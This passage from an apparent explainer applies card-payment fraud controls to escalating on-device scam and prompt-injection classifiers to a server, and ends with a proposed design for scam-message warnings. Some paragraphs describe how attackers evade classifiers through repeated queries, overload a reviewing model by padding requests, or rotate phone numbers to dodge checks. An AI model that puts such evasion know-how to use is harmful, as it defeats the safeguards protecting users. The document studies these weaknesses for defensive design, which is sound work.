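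The biggest difference from payments is that nothing caps the harm from a missed scam message. The floor limit caps the loss from any one offline payment, so a low rate of random checks only has to guard against small losses. The designer can't create a similar cap for missed scams by giving the model a stricter threshold. Limiting what the device may do on its own, for example by letting it warn but not delete, reduces the harm from false alarms but not from misses.

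The result also depends on the assumption that the server recognises every attack. If it has an independent 50% chance of recognising each attempt, the chance of catching at least one in 100 falls to 39%. If the attacker instead sends the same text 100 times, and there is a 50% chance that the server recognises that text at all, the chance of catching at least one is 32%, and it can never exceed 50% however many copies the attacker sends.

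The draw also has to happen somewhere the attacker doesn't control. In a shop, the terminal makes the draw, and the thief holds only the card. With scam messages, the recipient's phone can make it, since the scammer has no access to that phone. But if the classifier is checking the device's owner, as in Apple's plan to match photos, the owner could modify the software to skip the draw. The server would then have to select from the cases that reach it anyway.

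Some randomness in a classifier's answers may help against attacks, even if nobody planned it. Kisielewicz and colleagues ran a search that adjusted attacks using Jev's scores, and 43% of them got past the model within 300 queries each. But Jev doesn't always give the same answer to the same request, and when the researchers resubmitted the successful requests, it escalated them 60% of the time. Clef's answers never varied, so every request that got past it once did so again. An attacker who tests requests on a private copy can rely on the results only if the real system behaves identically.

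#### Finding out about misses

Random checks also measure misses, which matters more for classifiers than for cards. An issuer can count its bad offline payments once shops send them in, but a company may never learn that its on-device classifier wrongly cleared a case.

*WebOverlay* (2026) measured the effect of putting a lightweight model in front of the main one in a system that detects pop-ups covering web pages. The lightweight model could halve the main model's work, but it also discarded about a third of the real pop-ups, which no later stage could recover. The paper recommends running the main model on every page and using the lightweight one as a filter only to limit the load at peak times.

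A random sample at least gives an estimate of how large the loss is. If phones clear a million messages and the server checks a random 10,000 of them, finding ten scams would suggest about 1,000 in the whole million. With so few finds, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 500 to 1,800.

### Lists and counters need an identity that lasts

A hot card file works as long as the stolen card keeps its number and the thief goes on using it. Messaging apps can use lists of phone numbers and links in the same way. Google says its Messages app filters known spam by sender reputation and message content, and uses an AI model on the phone to look for scams in messages from unknown senders. Lists also protect privacy well, because the phone can check messages against them itself.

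Lists and counters both fail if the attacker can start again under a new name. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent spam from a newly registered SIM card to test how well messaging apps detect spam from the text alone. Because the SIM had no history, sender reputation and volume limits played no part in the test. A scammer can also switch to a new SIM, but a thief can't reset the count on a stolen card.

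Tying the record to the phone makes it harder for a user to start over with a clean record. Google's *Detect repeat abuse using device recall (beta)* describes a service that lets an app's developer store three yes-or-no values for each device. Google keeps the values on its servers, so they survive if the user reinstalls the app or resets the phone. Three values give eight combinations, enough to count from zero to seven. Google deletes the values three years after their last use and forbids developers to track people with them. It also suggests ignoring old values, so that someone who buys a second-hand phone doesn't inherit the previous owner's record.

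The Android Developers Blog (2025) describes a related signal that lets an app check whether a device has recently made an unusually large number of requests to Google's checking service. This is a kind of velocity check for automated abuse. Both signals cover only devices that run the developer's app, so they would not help against a text message a scammer sends from other equipment.

The recipient's phone can usefully count the messages it receives from each number. Someone who wants to win a stranger's trust over several weeks normally has to write from the same number, so the phone can check that number with the server after every tenth message. This count would miss a scammer who sends one message each to 10,000 people, because each phone receives only one. Only a server that combines reports from many phones could detect that pattern.

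### The one-way rule and its false alarms

For a classifier, the one-way rule would mean letting any one of several local checks send a case to the server, just as either the card or the terminal can send a payment online. Salman and colleagues call a similar arrangement "minority" voting, in which a message counts as spam if at least one detector flags it. They found that it made a group of varied detectors much harder to fool but raised the number of false alarms.

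Two of the tested apps illustrate the size of this effect. SMS Shield missed 27% of spam and wrongly flagged 8% of ordinary messages, while VeroSMS missed 24% and wrongly flagged 13%. If their errors were independent, a phone that accepted a flag from either app would miss only 6.5% of spam but would flag about 20% of ordinary messages. Few people would put up with that many warnings. The rule makes more sense if a flag leads to a quick server check, as it does for card payments in a shop, and the user sees a warning only if the server also finds a problem.

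This depends on letting the server clear what the phone has flagged. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) measured the effect of a stricter rule in a system that screens text for hidden instructions before it reaches an AI model's tools. The reviewing model could block a suspicious text but could not clear it. It classified 90 suspicious texts as harmless, and the system ignored those classifications. Of those texts, 57 were harmless and 33 were attacks.

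Ignoring the reviewer was therefore the better choice if missing an attack does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may well be true of hidden instructions, but the result also came from the reviewer seeing mostly the same text as the earlier stages.

The rule should also cover failures. *HydroJEV* (2026) describes an alarm system for water networks that accepts a harmless verdict from its fast model only if a second check agrees, and sends the case to a reviewer whenever the fast model fails to answer. A payment terminal with strict default codes is similarly cautious.

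Sending more cases to the server gives attackers another target, because they can try to overload it. Kisielewicz and colleagues calculated that if the fast model escalated 5% of ordinary requests, an examiner able to handle ten requests a second would reach capacity at about 200 ordinary requests a second. An attacker could make Clef escalate 97% of harmless requests by padding them, so about ten a second would be enough to fill the examiner. Overloading a card issuer this way would be harder, since every request needs a card and a merchant account. A classifier's designer needs to limit how many cases each device can send and decide what the device should do once it reaches that limit.

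### The server may make the same mistakes

The issuer's main advantage over the card terminal is that it has information the terminal lacks. A server that runs a larger model on the same text doesn't have this advantage. In that case, escalation helps only when the small model is wrong and the large one is right, as *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) points out.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen at random. This overlap was larger for models from the same company and, more worryingly, for more accurate models. A company that puts a small model on the phone and a larger model from the same family on the server should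 expect both to make some of the same mistakes.

Adding more models of the same kind may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The vote did worse even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

Deliberate attacks can give different results from these exam questions. Kisielewicz and colleagues searched for requests that got past Jev, and only 5% of those they found also got past Clef. An attack fitted closely to one model may depend on quirks that another model lacks, so using models from different developers on the phone and the server could give better protection than the exam results suggest. Using different models helps less when a case is hard for all of them. When Mitra and colleagues added severe noise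 to pictures of 100 kinds of object, the accuracy of both the small and the large model fell below 10%.

Giving the server different information is more dependable. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) compared two classifiers for spotting automated accounts on social media, one that read the posts and one that looked at the account's history. The study scored each by the chance that it would rank a random bot as more suspicious than a random person. When the bots' posts were rewritten to resemble human ones, the first classifier's score fell from 84% to 79%. The second stayed at 98%, because rewriting a post doesn't change the account's history.

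For messages, the server could record how old an account is, how many strangers it has contacted today and how many of them have complained. A new account has almost no history to judge, but being new is itself a reason for caution, as it is with the "New card" flag in a payment terminal.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Card fraud costs money, but other harms can be harder to repair. This is why Microsoft Defender can hold a suspicious file until the server returns a result.

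Scam messages often allow more time. Reading the message does no damage, and the victim may not send money until hours or weeks later. A server can therefore correct the phone's mistake after the message has arrived, and the phone can add a warning to a conversation already under way. Before copying a payment control, a designer needs to know how soon the harm can occur, because this determines whether the device has to wait for the server.

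### The cost to privacy

Asking the issuer about a card payment reveals very little extra, because the issuer will receive the payment details anyway. But sending a private message to a server reveals something the company running the server might otherwise never have seen.

Google has accepted weaker checks for this reason. Google states in *Staying One Step Ahead* that its scam detection for phone calls does not store the conversation or share it outside the phone. The feature is off by default and ignores calls with the user's contacts. Google says it may briefly process the contents of unencrypted text messages to detect spam. It told The Stack that only messages users had flagged as scams went to its server.

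Reports from users are a form of escalation with consent, but they miss the most important cases, because somebody who believes a scam won't report it. A random sample doesn't have this bias, but almost every message in it is innocent. Suppose a million people each receive five messages a day from unknown senders, and one in 1,000 of the messages that their phones clear is a scam. Checking a random 1% of the cleared messages would send about 50,000 a day to the server, of which only about 50 would be scams.

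The phone can reduce the intrusion by sending the sender's number or a link instead of the text, though the server then has less information to use. It can also limit random checks to people who have agreed to them. Those people may not be typical users, but scammers won't normally know who they are.

### A design for scam-message warnings

Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* describes a model on the phone that warns of a likely scam and lets the user dismiss the warning. The payment controls could be added around a feature like this, with the numbers here serving only as examples:

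| Control | What the phone does | What leaves the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Central list | Warns if the number, link or wording is on the latest list | Nothing |
| Fixed limit | Asks the server about any message from an unknown sender with a link, payment details or another number to call | The sender's number and those details |
| Count | Asks the server after every tenth message from the same unknown sender | The sender's number |
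| Random check | Sends 1% of the other messages from unknown senders that it would clear | The text, if the user has agreed |
| Rule for outages | Shows a mild caution on messages over the fixed limit and asks the server later | Nothing until the connection returns |

The local model can add a warning, but it can't remove one that comes from the list. The server can clear a message that the phone sent to it because of the fixed limit, since it may know that the number belongs to a real delivery company. If the server couldn't do this, people would get so many warnings about parcels that they would soon ignore them all.

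Suppose a scammer texts 10,000 people, spread evenly over a day, and the local model misses the scam because theText has no link and only asks for a reply. If one person in five has agreed to random checks, each text has a 0.2% chance of reaching the server, so on average the first check comes after about 500 texts, or a little over an hour. If the server recognises the scam and a new list reaches the phones an hour later, about 900 people will have received the text without a warning. Their phones can add a warning late, and the other 9,100 people will see one when the text arrives.

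A scammer who sends all 10,000 texts within ten minutes will finish before the new list arrives, so only the late warnings will help. If a scammer changes numbers after every 100 texts, there is an 82% chance that none of the texts from a given number is checked before the scammer drops it. The list therefore needs to include the wording of known scams as well as phone numbers.

Random checks need a penalty behind them, and suspending the sender's account would provide one. A mistaken suspension could cut off an honest person, so the company should require more evidence, such as complaints from several recipients, for a suspension than for a warning.

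The random check is almost useless against a slow scam aimed at one person, so the phone has to rely on the count and the fixed limit. After ten messages, the phone checks the sender's number with the server, which may find that 400 other people's phones have checked the same number that week. If the scammer has used a new number for each victim, the server will find nothing, and the next chance to catch the scam comes when the scammer sends a link or bank details, which are over the fixed limit. A careful scammer will try to move the conversation to another app before then, so the phone should treat an invitation to switch apps as over the limit too.
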